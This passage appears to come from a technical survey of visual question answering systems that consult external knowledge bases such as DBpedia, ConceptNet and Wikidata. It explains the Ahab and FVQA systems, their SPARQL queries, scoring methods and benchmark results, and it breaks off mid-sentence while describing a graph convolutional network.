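# Using external knowledge bases to answer visual questions beyond the training data

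## Background: visual questions, knowledge bases and kinds of unfamiliar question

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image, such as "How many giraffes are in the image?" The answer is usually a word or a short phrase. Most VQA systems learn from a fixed collection of images, questions and answers. No such collection can hold every fact that someone might ask about, so since 2015 researchers have connected VQA systems to knowledge bases, which store facts in a structured form that a program can query.

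*FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) contrasts counting giraffes, which requires only the image, with answering the question "What can the red object on the ground be used for?" about a photograph. The answer, firefighting, is not in the picture. A system has to recognise the object as a fire hydrant and get the fact that fire hydrants are used to fight fires from another source. The fact that an answer depends on is called its supporting fact, and the FVQA dataset ("fact-based VQA") pairs each of its 5,826 questions with one.

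The two sorts of question are less distinct than this pair suggests. A year earlier, in *Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015) asked three questions about a photograph of two giraffes: how many there are, whether the image relates to zoology, and what the animal has in common with a zebra. They labelled 1,256 of the 2,402 questions in their dataset as visual, 883 as common sense and 263 as needing a source like Wikipedia.

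General-purpose datasets contain few questions that require encyclopedic knowledge. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known early dataset. Crowd workers judged that only 5.5% of a sample of its questions required an adult's knowledge. For 18% of the sampled questions, at least six in ten workers thought common sense was necessary. A good score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system can use outside facts.

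### Choosing an answer or writing one

Most early systems chose from a closed answer list instead of composing answers. In the best model in *VQA*, one network turns the image into a list of 4,096 numbers and another turns the question into a list of 2,048. The model maps both lists to a common length of 1,024 and multiplies them entry by entry. A classifier then assigns a probability to each of 1,000 possible answers, and the model outputs the most probable one. These 1,000 are the most frequent answers in the training and validation data, and Agrawal and colleagues report that they cover 82.67% of the answers there. For the remaining sixth or so, the model cannot give the right answer, however well it processes the image. In Visual Genome, a larger dataset with more varied answers, the 1,000 most frequent answers cover only about 64%.

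That second figure comes from Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016), whose survey *Visual Question Answering* also tabulates 29 systems. Twenty-one choose their answers from a predefined set. The other eight generate their answers, and they include all five systems that used a knowledge base. This makes sense, since a system gains little from looking up a rare fact that it can't output.

The early neural generators produced text one word at a time, feeding each word back in as input until they produced an end marker. Present vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, use the same kind of loop at a much larger scale. At each step the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list, but it may lack the fact needed to answer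 correctly. Unless something supplies that fact when the question is asked, the model has to rely on knowledge in the weights, meaning whatever it absorbed in training and can state without looking anything up.

### Triples, graphs and queries

A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the triples form a graph with entries as nodes and relations as links. A program can follow a chain of these links. For the zoology question above, the chain runs from giraffe to herbivorous animals, then to animal, then to zoology.

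The usual standard for writing triples down is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), and the usual language for searching them is SPARQL. A SPARQL query is a set of triples with gaps. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the database returns every way of filling them that makes all the triples true at once. Wang and colleagues use a pattern of three triples in FVQA. For an image with a cat and a dog in it, and with the technical preamble left out, it looks like this in SPARQL:

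```
SELECT ?x ?y WHERE {
  ?x :Grounded  :Img1 .
  ?x :VC-Type   :Object .
  ?x :CapableOf ?y .
}
```

The first line inside the braces restricts ?x to things a detector has found in image 1. The next line keeps only objects, not scenes or actions. The last line finds what each object is capable of. The results include (Dog, Playing Frisbee), (Cat, Chasing Rats) and (Cat, Climbing Trees), so a system asked "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" can match the question's words to the last pair and return "cat".

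Two of the three lines concern the photograph, and only the third draws on general knowledge. The query works because someone has already connected the cat in the picture to the knowledge base's entry for cats, a step called entity linking. If that link is wrong, the query will return accurate facts about the wrong entity.

### Five knowledge bases

Freebase was the largest general-purpose knowledge base when this line of research began. Metaweb, a company that Google later bought, opened it to the public in March 2007. It combined data harvested from Wikipedia, the music database MusicBrainz and other sources with entries that users added. By January 2014 it held about 44 million topics and 2.4 billion facts. In December of that year Google announced that it would close Freebase and help move the data to Wikidata. The site went offline on 2 May 2016.

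Wikidata, its successor, is a sister project of Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts it, and the German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, does most of the development. Volunteers edit it, and bots import whole databases into it. It started in October 2012 and held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. It had about 16 billion triples according to a 2025 count.

Each Wikidata item has a number that distinguishes it from others with the same name. Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, for example, and the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. Editors can attach a date or a reference to a statement, such as the year of a population figure, and can mark a value as current or known to be wrong. Wikidata is still active, but its growth has strained the public query service. The operators split the graph in two in May 2025. In June 2026 they chose new database software, and they aim to move all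 queries to it by mid-2027.

DBpedia's programs extract the structured parts of Wikipedia articles, such as the fact box in the corner and the category labels, and convert them into triples. Groups at the Free University of Berlin and Leipzig University started the project with the company OpenLink Software and published the first dataset in 2007. Leipzig and the University of Mannheim are among its current maintainers. The April 2016 release described 6.0 million entities in 9.5 billion triples, of which 1.3 billion came from the English Wikipedia. The June 2021 snapshot held over 850 million triples. The difference probably reflects what each release includes more than any loss of facts.

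ConceptNet and WebChild hold commonsense facts that an encyclopedia would not include. Software produced much of ConceptNet by converting sentences from the Open Mind Common Sense project into triples such as (Lighthouse, UsedFor, SignalingDanger). WebChild's builders extracted its facts automatically from the Web, and FVQA takes comparisons from it, such as (Giraffe, Taller, Rhino). FVQA uses only the facts that involve something its detectors can recognise: 119,721 from ConceptNet, 38,576 from WebChild and 35,152 from DBpedia. Two thirds of these ConceptNet facts use the relation RelatedTo, as in (Horse, RelatedTo, Zebra), which seems too vague to answer many questions.

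Choosing among these sources involves a trade-off between accuracy and scale. Wang and colleagues chose DBpedia for their 2015 system, Ahab, because its data are more accurate than facts extracted automatically from free text. But for FVQA they added ConceptNet and WebChild, arguing that building knowledge bases by hand does not scale.

Both papers list Freebase among the available knowledge bases, but neither system ran on it. *Building a Large-scale Multimodal Knowledge Base System for Answering Visual Queries* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes another visual query system that did not use Freebase. Its knowledge base was built from labelled scene photographs, and the paper cites Freebase only as an example of a knowledge base made from text. Some visual systems outside VQA did use Freebase data. *Answering Visual-Relational Queries in Web-Extracted Knowledge Graphs* (Oñoro-Rubio,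 Niepert and colleagues, 2017) introduces ImageGraph, which links 14,870 entities to about 830,000 images from the web. Its entities and relations come from FB15k, a subset of Freebase. The paper's methods predict how the things in two images are related, or retrieve images that stand in given relations, but they take structured queries rather than questions in ordinary language. *Reasoning About Object Affordances in a Knowledge Base Representation* (Zhu, Fathi and Li) uses Freebase less. It predicts what a person can do with an object, such as ride it or lift it, using real-world weights and sizes from Freebase's animal entries and from Amazon and eBay listings. These were stored in a separate knowledge base covering 40 objects, and the task was not VQA. Some lesser-known VQA system may have queried Freebase directly, but the prominent early ones did not, so its closure had little effect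 on this field.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar question

An out-of-distribution question differs systematically from the training questions in its answer, its answer pattern, or the entity or event it concerns. These differences need different remedies, and a system that handles one may fail on another.

An unseen answer is one that never occurs among the training answers. Phrases such as "herbivorous animal", "road infrastructure" and "portable electronics" appear in the 2015 dataset of Wang and colleagues but not in the 300,000 questions of the much larger VQA dataset. A system that can only choose from a fixed list of training answers gets every such question wrong, because the correct answer is not on the list. A knowledge base query can return any entry, including those that no training example mentioned.

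When answer frequencies change between training and test, each answer may be familiar, but how often it is correct differs. In the original VQA data, "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". A model can exploit such regularities without using the image. Agrawal and colleagues found that a network given only the question reached about 50% accuracy, against 58% for the same design with the image. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, describe two rearrangements of the data, VQA-CP and C-VQA, that researchers made to expose this reliance on answer frequencies. In a split of this sort, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most common in the test. A knowledge base would not obviously help here, because stored facts about tennis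 don't show which sport is in a photograph.

Unseen entities are particular people, buildings, species or products that the training data did not cover. They are a separate problem from unseen answers, because the answer to a question about one may be ordinary, such as a year or a country. The system must recognise the entity and have a fact about it, and a knowledge base directly supplies only the fact. Ahab's object detector, for example, covered 224 classes. DBpedia has entries for hundreds of thousands of species, but Ahab could look up an animal outside the detector's classes only if another part of the system, or the wording of the question, named it.

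The last kind of unfamiliar question concerns events after training ended. The entity may be familiar from the training data, such as a football club or a government office, but facts about it have since changed, so the model's weights produce an answer that used to be correct. A knowledge base can provide the current answer, but only once somebody has entered the change. The categories can overlap, since a question about a stadium that opened last month involves both an unseen entity and a recent event.

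### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to score a VQA system is string match: an answer counts as correct only if it is the same string as the reference answer. Wang and colleagues score FVQA this way after removing differences between singular and plural. The VQA dataset has ten human answers for each question and a softer rule:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Before comparing answers, the scoring program lowercases them, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles. It also averages the result over every subset of nine of the ten people, which lowers the marks slightly, so an answer that exactly three people gave earns 0.9 instead of 1.

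A question that Wu and colleagues reproduce from the dataset shows that a score can depend heavily on wording. Asked where the magazines in a picture were, three people wrote "stool", three "on stool", two "on bar stool", one "on table" and one "on chair". By the formula, "on bar stool" scores two thirds of a mark, and "bar stool", which nobody wrote, scores zero. Under this kind of matching, people agree with one another only 83% of the time on the real photographs, partly because the matching ignores synonyms.

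Some early papers also report Wu-Palmer similarity (WUPS), which scores an answer by how close it is to the correct one in a taxonomy of words. It works only for single words and can score wrong answers far too highly. On one dataset in the survey, a guessing baseline scores 6.65% by exact match but 73.44% under the most lenient WUPS setting.

The alternative is to have people mark the answers. For Ahab, five examiners rated each answer from 1 ("totally wrong") to 5 ("perfect"), and anything above 3 counted as right. The examiners had not written the questions and did not know whether an answer came from a person or a program. Human answers scored 92.0%. Marking by hand can handle synonyms and open-ended requests such as "List the close relatives of the animal", where correct answers would almost never have identical wording. But it is slow, and another panel might judge the same answers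 differently.

The scoring method affects measured accuracy on unfamiliar questions. A system that picks from a closed answer list produces strings in exactly the form the annotators used, while a model that writes freely may give a correct answer in words no annotator chose. String match therefore tends to underestimate the free-writing model's accuracy, especially when the right answer is a rare phrase with several names. Accuracy measured by string match is not directly comparable to accuracy judged by human examiners.

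## Why looking facts up should help where training data run out

A VQA system that learns only from images paired with questions and answers needs an example, or a close match, for every fact it must supply. Wang and colleagues called the number of examples this would take "completely prohibitive", because it grows combinatorially. Their own detectors cover 326 object classes, which makes 52,975 possible pairs, and each pair gives a separate question for "Which is bigger?", another for "Which is faster?" and so on. Most of those pairs will never appear together in a labelled photograph.

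A system that looks facts up has less to learn. The system in FVQA has to recognise the 326 classes and sort questions into 32 types of query, but it gets the comparisons from WebChild. Adding a new kind of object requires training a detector for it, but the knowledge base may already hold its comparisons with everything else. The training effort grows roughly with the number of classes plus the number of query types, while the number of answerable questions grows with their combinations.

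In their 2015 paper on Ahab, Wang and colleagues argued that a network of the kind then in use would have to be "implausibly large" to store even the contents of DBpedia in its weights, and DBpedia covers only a small part of what a system would need to reason about the world. Wu and colleagues concluded more generally that designers should separate reasoning, which a network can learn, from the storage of facts.

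A separate store can also grow without retraining. Teney and van den Hengel (2019), in *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data*, objected to the usual attempt to "fit the world" in a network's weights. Before answering each question, their system retrieves related material and briefly adjusts its weights to it. The collection it retrieves from can expand after training. They used question-answer pairs and image captions instead of a knowledge base, but the same argument applies to knowledge bases. If an editor adds a new bridge to Wikidata in the morning, a system that queries the live data can use the entry that afternoon. The bridge's name need not have appeared among the training answers, because the network learned which query to run.

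The last advantage is that people can inspect how the system reached an answer. When a network maps an image and question directly to an answer, users can't tell whether it used the picture or repeated a common training answer. Ahab can show the links it followed. Given photographs of a railway station and an airport, it listed "transport infrastructure" as a common property because both scene labels lead to that category in DBpedia. Anyone who doubts the answer can check the scene labels and the category links separately.

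Wu and colleagues estimated how many visual questions a knowledge base could help answer. They used Visual Genome, where people have annotated each image with a scene graph, a diagram of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and they treated these graphs as the output of a perfect vision system. For 40.02% of the questions, the correct answer was among the labels in the image's graph. They then looked up every object and attribute in DBpedia, WebChild and ConceptNet and added the triples they retrieved (looking up "cat" added "mammal", for example), which raised the share to 79.58%.

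That measures whether the right answer is available. Accuracy would be lower, because a program would still have to pick the right word from a much longer list. Some matches may also be accidental. Colours were among the most frequent answers missing from the scene graphs, and a triple stating that snow is white would add "white" to the list without giving any information about the colour of a car in the picture.

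### Four steps and a break-even point

For a system that answers only from its knowledge base, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = coverage × linking × retrieval × use

Coverage is the chance that the knowledge base contains the supporting fact. Linking is the chance that the system then matches the thing in the image to the right entry. Retrieval is the chance that it then selects the supporting fact, and use is the chance that it turns this fact into a correct answer. For the question about the fire hydrant, the knowledge base has to contain the triple, the detector has to label the red object a hydrant, the query has to retrieve what hydrants are for, not where they stand, and the output has to be "firefighting". Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them doesn't assume the steps are independent.

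With invented values, the product might be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45. The system would then fail on more than half of the questions, even though each of the four steps succeeds at least 70% of the time. Lookup is more accurate than answering from memory only when the product exceeds m, the accuracy of a model that answers the same questions from memory. Here, lookup would beat a model with m = 0.3 and lose to one with m = 0.6. A complete knowledge base would raise the product only to 0.50, while raising retrieval from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.58.

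*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) provides measured values for the same arithmetic in a text experiment. It tested a small language model on 300 queries, none of which the model could answer without stored notes. When the memory could hold only a limited number of notes, the model received the required fact for 47.3% of the queries and answered about 73% of those correctly. The product is 34.6%, but measured accuracy was 36.3%, so the model answered a few queries correctly without receiving the fact. The formula leaves out these lucky answers, which may be more common in VQA, where a system can confuse two species and still name the right continent.

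Sorting real failures by step is harder. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports a manual classification of 1,200 failures on ViQuAE, a dataset of questions about people, places and other named entities shown in images. In 26.0% of cases, the entity was absent from the Wikipedia and Wikidata collection. In 12.1%, the entity was present but retrieval missed it, and in 8.2%, the model answered wrongly despite correct retrieval. Most of the rest involved questions needing several facts, ambiguous wording, unreadable text in the image or uncertain annotation. The scheme has no category for mistaking one entity for another, so these linking errors are probably spread among the other categories.

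Current systems can usually also answer from memory, which complicates the comparison. A model that ignored every bad lookup and fell back on what it had learned could score higher than either method alone, but models don't always do this. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text question about where George H. W. Bush was educated. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale without retrieval, but answered Texas A&M after a search returned a passage that places his presidential library on that university's campus. Across the paper's dataset, retrieval helped with rarely mentioned combinations of entity and relation but could override correct memories of well-known ones. The break-even condition is therefore best applied to one kind of question at a time, since a system's average can hide gains on rare facts and losses on common ones.

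### When the picture itself is unfamiliar

Lookup helps most clearly when a model is familiar with an object but not with the fact being asked about. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model has seen thousands of fire hydrants but almost nothing about who invented them. Its m on such questions might be 0.2, while linking stays at 0.8 and the product at 0.45.

Suppose the object is a beetle absent from the training images. Again m is 0.2, but linking may fall too, because the recogniser also learned from a fixed collection of images. If linking falls to 0.3, the product is 0.17 and lookup does worse than memory, even though the knowledge base is unchanged. Linking would have to exceed about 0.35 for lookup to do better. With lookup, the system no longer needs training examples for every fact about the beetle, but it still needs some way to identify the beetle.

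The early systems had this weakness by design. Ahab needed no VQA training data, but its object detectors were trained on two fixed image collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO. It still did worse than people on purely visual questions, which Wang and colleagues attributed mainly to detection errors that they said were not the focus of their paper. In FVQA, they traced failures to missing or wrong visual concepts, misread questions and choosing the wrong fact.

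Newer systems often replace the list of classes with an image search. They use CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions, to turn the user's photograph and an encyclopedia's pictures into lists of numbers, then pick the entries whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. A new entity needs only an entry with a picture, so the index can grow without retraining. But adding entries doesn't change CLIP itself. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) argues that CLIP favours pictures that look alike and often misses the right entity, especially a rare one. Re-ranking the results can't recover an entity that the search never returned.

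Recent evidence suggests that perception is now the larger obstacle for some models. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 1,257 ViQuAE questions to four vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A language model acting as judge read the reasoning behind each wrong answer. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the entity for another, and the models corrected 84.9% of these when the question named the entity. Naming the entity therefore removed nearly two thirds of all errors, without supplying the facts needed to answer. This weakens the case for lookup, because better recognition raises m as well as linking, and the models mostly had the facts for these questions already.

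*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for four somewhat older models. The researchers counted an entity as recognised if the model said yes to its correct name and no to three wrong ones. When a model passed this check but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the entity named. Cases where the model still failed made up 50.7–63.8% of all examples about plants and animals, and 36.8–37.7% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Unrecognised entities accounted for at most 26.4% of examples in the first group and 22.7% in the second.

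Part of the difference comes from how recognition was tested. Confirming a name is easier than producing one, and Vo and colleagues drew the wrong names at random from the same broad group, such as mammals, so rough recognition could be enough to pass. A lookup system has to find the right entry without being given a name, so the test by Min and colleagues is the better measure of linking. Vo and colleagues also discarded every question that any of their models could answer with a blank image, which removed many easy ones. Even so, their results show that many failures remain after the entity has been named, and supplying the fact is the obvious remedy for those.

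### Could larger training sets absorb the facts?

The rival view is that lookup is a temporary aid, because models trained on enough text will hold the facts themselves. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this view in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave language models the original passage up to the answer. If a model could usually supply the answer, they counted the fact as encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. The 2015 capacity argument was reasonable for the networks of the time, but it no longer holds for facts of this kind.

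As a model's memory becomes more reliable, looking facts up beats relying on memory for fewer questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found this pattern in text question answering. It tested systems that retrieved a passage only when memory seemed unreliable, based on a threshold set separately for each type of relation. Small models retrieved passages for almost every question, and large ones did so much less often.

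The usual reply is that models lack rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents it saw in training, and that retrieval reduces this dependence. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. The newer results weaken the claim that rare facts are missing, since the best models encoded them nearly as often as popular ones. But when Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in other words, or in reverse (which band first played at a certain club, instead of where the band first played), these models still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without extended reasoning. The gap in recall between popular and rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points. Reasoning before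 answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly. The break-even condition depends only on the model's answers, so a fact that it encodes but can't recall adds nothing to m, and a lookup can still help by supplying that fact.

New facts are a stronger reason to look things up. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change over time, so their 95–98% figure does not cover office-holders, records or recent openings. A larger training set may cover more rare subjects, but it still lacks facts that emerged after it was collected.

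## Whole-system comparisons: answering by querying DBpedia and ConceptNet

The earliest evidence on lookup comes from tests of whole systems. Researchers built a VQA program around a knowledge base, gave it and an ordinary neural network the same questions, and compared the scores. Ahab, which Wang and colleagues built in 2015, is the easiest of these programs to follow because its designers wrote most of the steps by hand.

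### How Ahab turns a photograph into a query

Ahab first labels the photograph. An object detector locates objects from 224 classes, a scene classifier selects the three most probable of 205 kinds of place, and a third network selects the ten most probable of 147 attributes, which include actions, sports and other objects. Ahab stores the results as triples, such as (Img, contain, Obj-1) and (Obj-1, name, ObjCat-giraffe) for a photograph of a giraffe.

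One more triple, (ObjCat-giraffe, same-concept, KB:Giraffe), connects the label to DBpedia. Ahab has only a few hundred labels, so it links them to entities with a fixed table of matches. If the detector labels the giraffe correctly, the link is correct too.

Ahab processes the question separately, using Quepy, a Python tool for turning questions into database queries. Quepy tags each word with its part of speech and compares the sentence with patterns for 23 templates. One template is for questions about when an object was introduced, and another is for questions about what two things have in common. If someone asks what "the right animal" has in common with a zebra, Ahab identifies the animal by comparing the positions of those it detected, and finds the zebra by searching DBpedia for an entry with that name. Wikipedia's redirects cover many alternative names, so "flying disc" and "frisbee"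 lead to the same entry.

Each template has its own query. For the giraffe and the zebra it is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?cat WHERE {
  KB:Giraffe subject/broader?/broader? ?cat .
  KB:Zebra   subject/broader?/broader? ?cat .
}
```

Here "subject" leads from an entry to one of its categories, and "broader" leads from a category to a larger one. The question mark after "broader" makes that step optional. The query returns every category within three steps of both animals, including herbivorous animals and megafauna of Africa. Wang and colleagues stopped at three steps because longer chains end in categories that are too general.

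Some templates need only one step, such as reading an animal's class from its Wikipedia fact box. The question whether an image is related to some concept needs a hand-made score:

score = 50 × f₁ + f₂

The value of f₁ is 1 if a Wikipedia link joins the two entries directly or if the concept is a category of the object within three steps, and 0 otherwise. The value of f₂ is the number of other entries that have links with both. Ahab answers "yes" if any label in the image scores above 50, and it uses the same score to choose between two images. When asked which of two photographs was more related to transportation, it scored the labels "vehicles" and "road" in one at 145 and 142, and "furniture" and "office" in the other at 14 each.

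Ahab then prints the answer and, for questions that need outside knowledge, the path that led to it. For a photograph with bananas and the question "Is there any tropical fruit?", it prints "yes" and gives the link from banana to tropical fruit as the reason. Ahab gave reasons for 45% of the test questions, and the human examiners accepted more than 80% of those reasons.

### Ahab against a neural network

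Five people wrote the 2,402 questions in the test set, KB-VQA, by filling in the 23 templates for 700 photographs. The baseline was a neural network that takes in the image and the question and writes an answer word by word. The examiners accepted 69.6% of Ahab's answers, 36.2% of the baseline's and 92.0% of the human answers.

Ahab's lead over the baseline was widest on questions that needed encyclopedic knowledge. Ahab scored 87.0% on the 46 questions about an animal's place in the taxonomy, 76.9% on those about common properties, and 46.9% on those about the year an object was introduced. The baseline scored 0 on all three types. Ahab also scored higher than people on two templates, but each had very few questions. It got 15 of 17 right on an animal's close relatives, compared with 13 for people, and three of four on things introduced in the same year, compared with two.

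The results for each template also show that about 30% of Ahab's lead over the baseline did not come from DBpedia. Overall, Ahab answered about 800 more questions correctly. Roughly 240 of these came from five templates: naming the scene, naming an action, naming an object's colour, listing the objects, and deciding whether two objects are the same thing. The queries for these templates read only the triples that Ahab wrote about the photograph.

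The choice of baseline is a larger problem. KB-VQA was too small to train a network, so Wang and colleagues trained the baseline on the much bigger VQA dataset. They described this as an unfair advantage for the baseline, presumably because it had many more training examples, but it was also a handicap. Answers in the VQA dataset average 1.1 words, so the network had little opportunity to learn to write lists. It scored 1.9% when asked to list the objects in an image, a task that requires no outside knowledge. Its zero scores on questions about ingredients and taxonomy probably reflect unfamiliar kinds of question as well as missing facts.

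Ahab had no such difficulty, because the people who wrote the questions used the same 23 templates that its parser recognises. In a revised version of the paper published in 2017, Wang and colleagues said the main limitation was that a question must fit one of these templates, but added that new ones are fairly easy to write.

The 2017 version also has a stronger baseline, with twice as many memory cells, which scored 44.5%. This cut Ahab's lead from 33 points to 25, and the baseline now did better on colours (36.6% against 29.8%). It still scored 0 on taxonomy, ingredients, common properties and years of introduction. The gap was almost the same when answers were scored by string match (56.00% for Ahab and 31.74% for the baseline), so lenient examiners don't explain the result. I think Ahab's advantage on encyclopedic questions was real, but we can't infer much from its size about how a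 network trained on such questions would have done.

### FVQA: learning which query to run

The FVQA system, which Wang and colleagues described a year after Ahab, replaces the hand-written question patterns with a recurrent network that assigns each question to one of 32 query types. Each type specifies the relation to look up, the kind of thing in the image (an object, a scene or an action), and whether the answer is that thing or the knowledge-base entry at the other end of the triple.

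For "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?", the correct type is CapableOf, object, image. The first two parts complete the SPARQL query from the Background section. To choose among the triples that it returns, the program removes frequent words such as "which" and "the" from the question, and compares what remains with the far end of each triple:

s = |fact words ∩ question words| / |fact words ∪ question words|

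The program scores each candidate by dividing the number of words it shares with the question's remaining keywords by the number of distinct words in both together. Here the remaining keywords are "climb trees". Once the program has reduced the words to a common form, "Climbing Trees" shares both of its words with the question and scores 2/2 = 1. Two of the other candidates, "Chasing Rats" and "Playing Frisbee", each score 0/4 = 0. The program therefore selects the triple (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees) and answers "cat", the part of the triple that matches the image.

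This method does not work if the answer is at the other end of the triple, as in "What can the red object on the ground be used for?", because the question does not contain the words of the answer. The program instead first identifies what the question is about, using words like "left" or "small" for objects and the most probable label for scenes and actions. It then collects every triple that has this thing and the predicted relation, and ranks the possible answers by how often they occurred in training. An answer that never occurred in training can still be returned, but it ranks below every candidate that did, which is odd for a system meant to go beyond its training answers.

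### Where the FVQA system gained

Wang and colleagues randomly split the 2,190 photographs into training and test halves five times, with about 2,900 questions in each half, and averaged the results. They trained the best baseline, a network that had led on the VQA dataset, first on that dataset and then on FVQA. The human volunteers could use books, Wikipedia and Google.

In one version of the test, the researchers supplied the correct query type by hand to see how many errors would remain (an oracle experiment). The table gives string-match accuracy in per cent.

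| System | All questions | Answer in the image | Answer in the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 43.14 | 49.93 | 11.61 |
| FVQA system | 56.91 | 66.32 | 12.39 |
| FVQA system, correct query type supplied | 63.63 | 73.69 | 15.95 |
| People | 77.99 | 82.97 | 54.47 |

The classifier's first choice of query type was correct for 64.94% of the questions. The standard system therefore runs queries for the classifier's three most probable types. When the system used only the first choice, its answer accuracy fell to 52.56%.

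The two columns on the right matter more than the overall score. The FVQA system beat the baseline by 16 points when the answer was in the image, but by only 0.78 points when the answer had to come from the knowledge base, a difference of about four of the roughly 505 test questions of that kind. Only 995 of the 5,826 questions need an answer from the knowledge base, so they hardly affect the total, and nearly all of the 14-point lead comes from questions with an answer in the image.

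In those questions, the knowledge base helps the program choose among the few things it has detected. That is useful, but a model with a closed answer list could also answer "cat". Questions with answers in the knowledge base are much closer to the original reason for lookup, and lookup made almost no difference on them. String match understates performance because it rejects "cooking" when the reference answer is "preparing food", and even people scored only 54.47% under it. But the baseline was scored the same way, so string match is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage.

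The results on comparisons such as "Which is faster?" are also disappointing, because these were the clearest example of facts too numerous to learn from labelled photographs. On the questions that depend on WebChild, which supplies these comparisons, the baseline scored 52.85% and the FVQA system 48.74%. The difference may be chance, since each split had only about 180 such test questions and the baseline's score varied by about five points between splits. The query classifier was most accurate on these questions, at 83.15%, so misread questions were not the main problem. *Visual Question Answering Using External Knowledge* (Narasimhan, 2019), a thesis on later FVQA systems, describes one likely cause. The triple sometimes lists the two things in the opposite order from the one expected, so the program returns the wrong one.

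Wang and colleagues give examples of the three causes of failure mentioned in section 2, but no counts:

- The vision networks missed or mislabelled something. Asked which animal can rest standing up, the system had detected a person and a cart but not the horse. It retrieved the fact that people can stand up for themselves, and answered "people".
- The classifier chose the wrong query type. Asked which object "is utilized to chill food", it looked for an IsA relation instead of UsedFor, found that an oven is a device to heat food, and answered "oven".
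- Several facts fitted the query and the program ranked the wrong one first. This is how "cooking" came out ahead of "preparing food" for a photograph of a kitchen.

Supplying the correct query type removes errors in predicting it, and this raised accuracy by less than seven points. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from recognition, the choice among facts, or wording.

The system also answered at least 15.79% of the questions correctly without selecting the annotated supporting fact, since it selected that fact for only 41.12% of the questions but answered 56.91% correctly. Sometimes another fact may have served equally well. In other cases the system was probably lucky, since any triple about the cat gives the answer "cat" when the answer is taken from the image end of the triple. Section 2 listed inspection as an advantage of lookup, and these figures are a reason to check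 the displayed fact even when the answer is correct.

### Replacing the query with learned retrieval

Word overlap fails when the question and the fact use different words, as when a question asks what is used to "make a cake" and the fact is about baking. Narasimhan and Schwing (2018), in *Straight to the Facts*, addressed this by training a network to score facts directly, without a SPARQL query.

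The system first uses a classifier to predict which of 13 relations the question is about, and discards all facts with other relations. It represents facts using GloVe vectors, which describe each word with 100 numbers such that words with related meanings tend to have similar numbers. It averages the vectors for the words at each end of a triple and joins the two averages, so every fact becomes a list of 200 numbers. A second network turns the question and the detected objects, scenes and actions into another list of 200. The system picks the fact whose list points in the direction closest to the question's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Another classifier then chooses which end of that triple to output, and is correct 97.3% of the time.

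The choice of wrong facts in training greatly affected accuracy. For each question, the network learned to score the correct fact above 99 others. When these 99 were random, the system found the correct fact for only 20.17% of the test questions. Retraining it on wrong facts that it had scored highly raised the figure to 38.65%, and a second such round raised it to 64.5%. Random facts are mostly too easy to reject, so the network learns little from them.

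Accuracy on FVQA rose from 56.91% to 62.20%. The researchers also reworded 100 questions with synonyms, for example changing "What in the bowl can you eat?" to "What in the bowl is edible?" Their system answered 89 correctly and the FVQA system 61. Both systems scored above their averages on the full test, so the reworded questions were probably easy in other ways. Still, the gap between the two systems fits the idea that word matching was a weakness.

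Narasimhan later split this system's results by the source of the answer. Accuracy was 29.40% when the answer came from the knowledge base, more than twice the FVQA system's 12.39%, and 76.32% when it came from the image. Together these figures give an overall accuracy of about 68%, but the thesis elsewhere reports 62.20% for the same system, and I can't find an explanation for the difference. Even if the 29.40% is several points too high, learned retrieval seems to have helped with the questions where the original queries failed.

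The system's accuracy depended heavily on recognizing named objects, scenes and actions. When a variant used general image features from a pretrained network instead, with the same knowledge base and retrieval method, accuracy fell to 26.68%, well below the 43.14% of the best baseline without a knowledge base. That baseline also used general image features. The published comparisons therefore change two things at once, because the systems with a knowledge base also received a list of named things in the picture. None of these papers tested the baseline with the same list, which might have closed part of the gap.

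### Considering many facts together

Both of these systems base each answer on a single fact. *Out of the Box* (Narasimhan, Lazebnik and Schwing, 2018) instead retrieved 100 facts for each question and used a network to compare all the possible answers at once. To retrieve the facts, the program ranks them by how similar their words are to those in the question and in the image's labels, again using GloVe vectors. The correct fact comes first for only 22.6% of questions but is among the top 100 for 84.8%.

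The program then drops facts whose relation does not match the question and builds a small graph from the rest. Every entry that appears in a remaining fact becomes a node, up to 200 of them, and two nodes have a link if they share a fact. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing the entry, the question and the contents of the image. A graph convolutional network then updates these lists by mixing each node's numbers with those of its neighbours:

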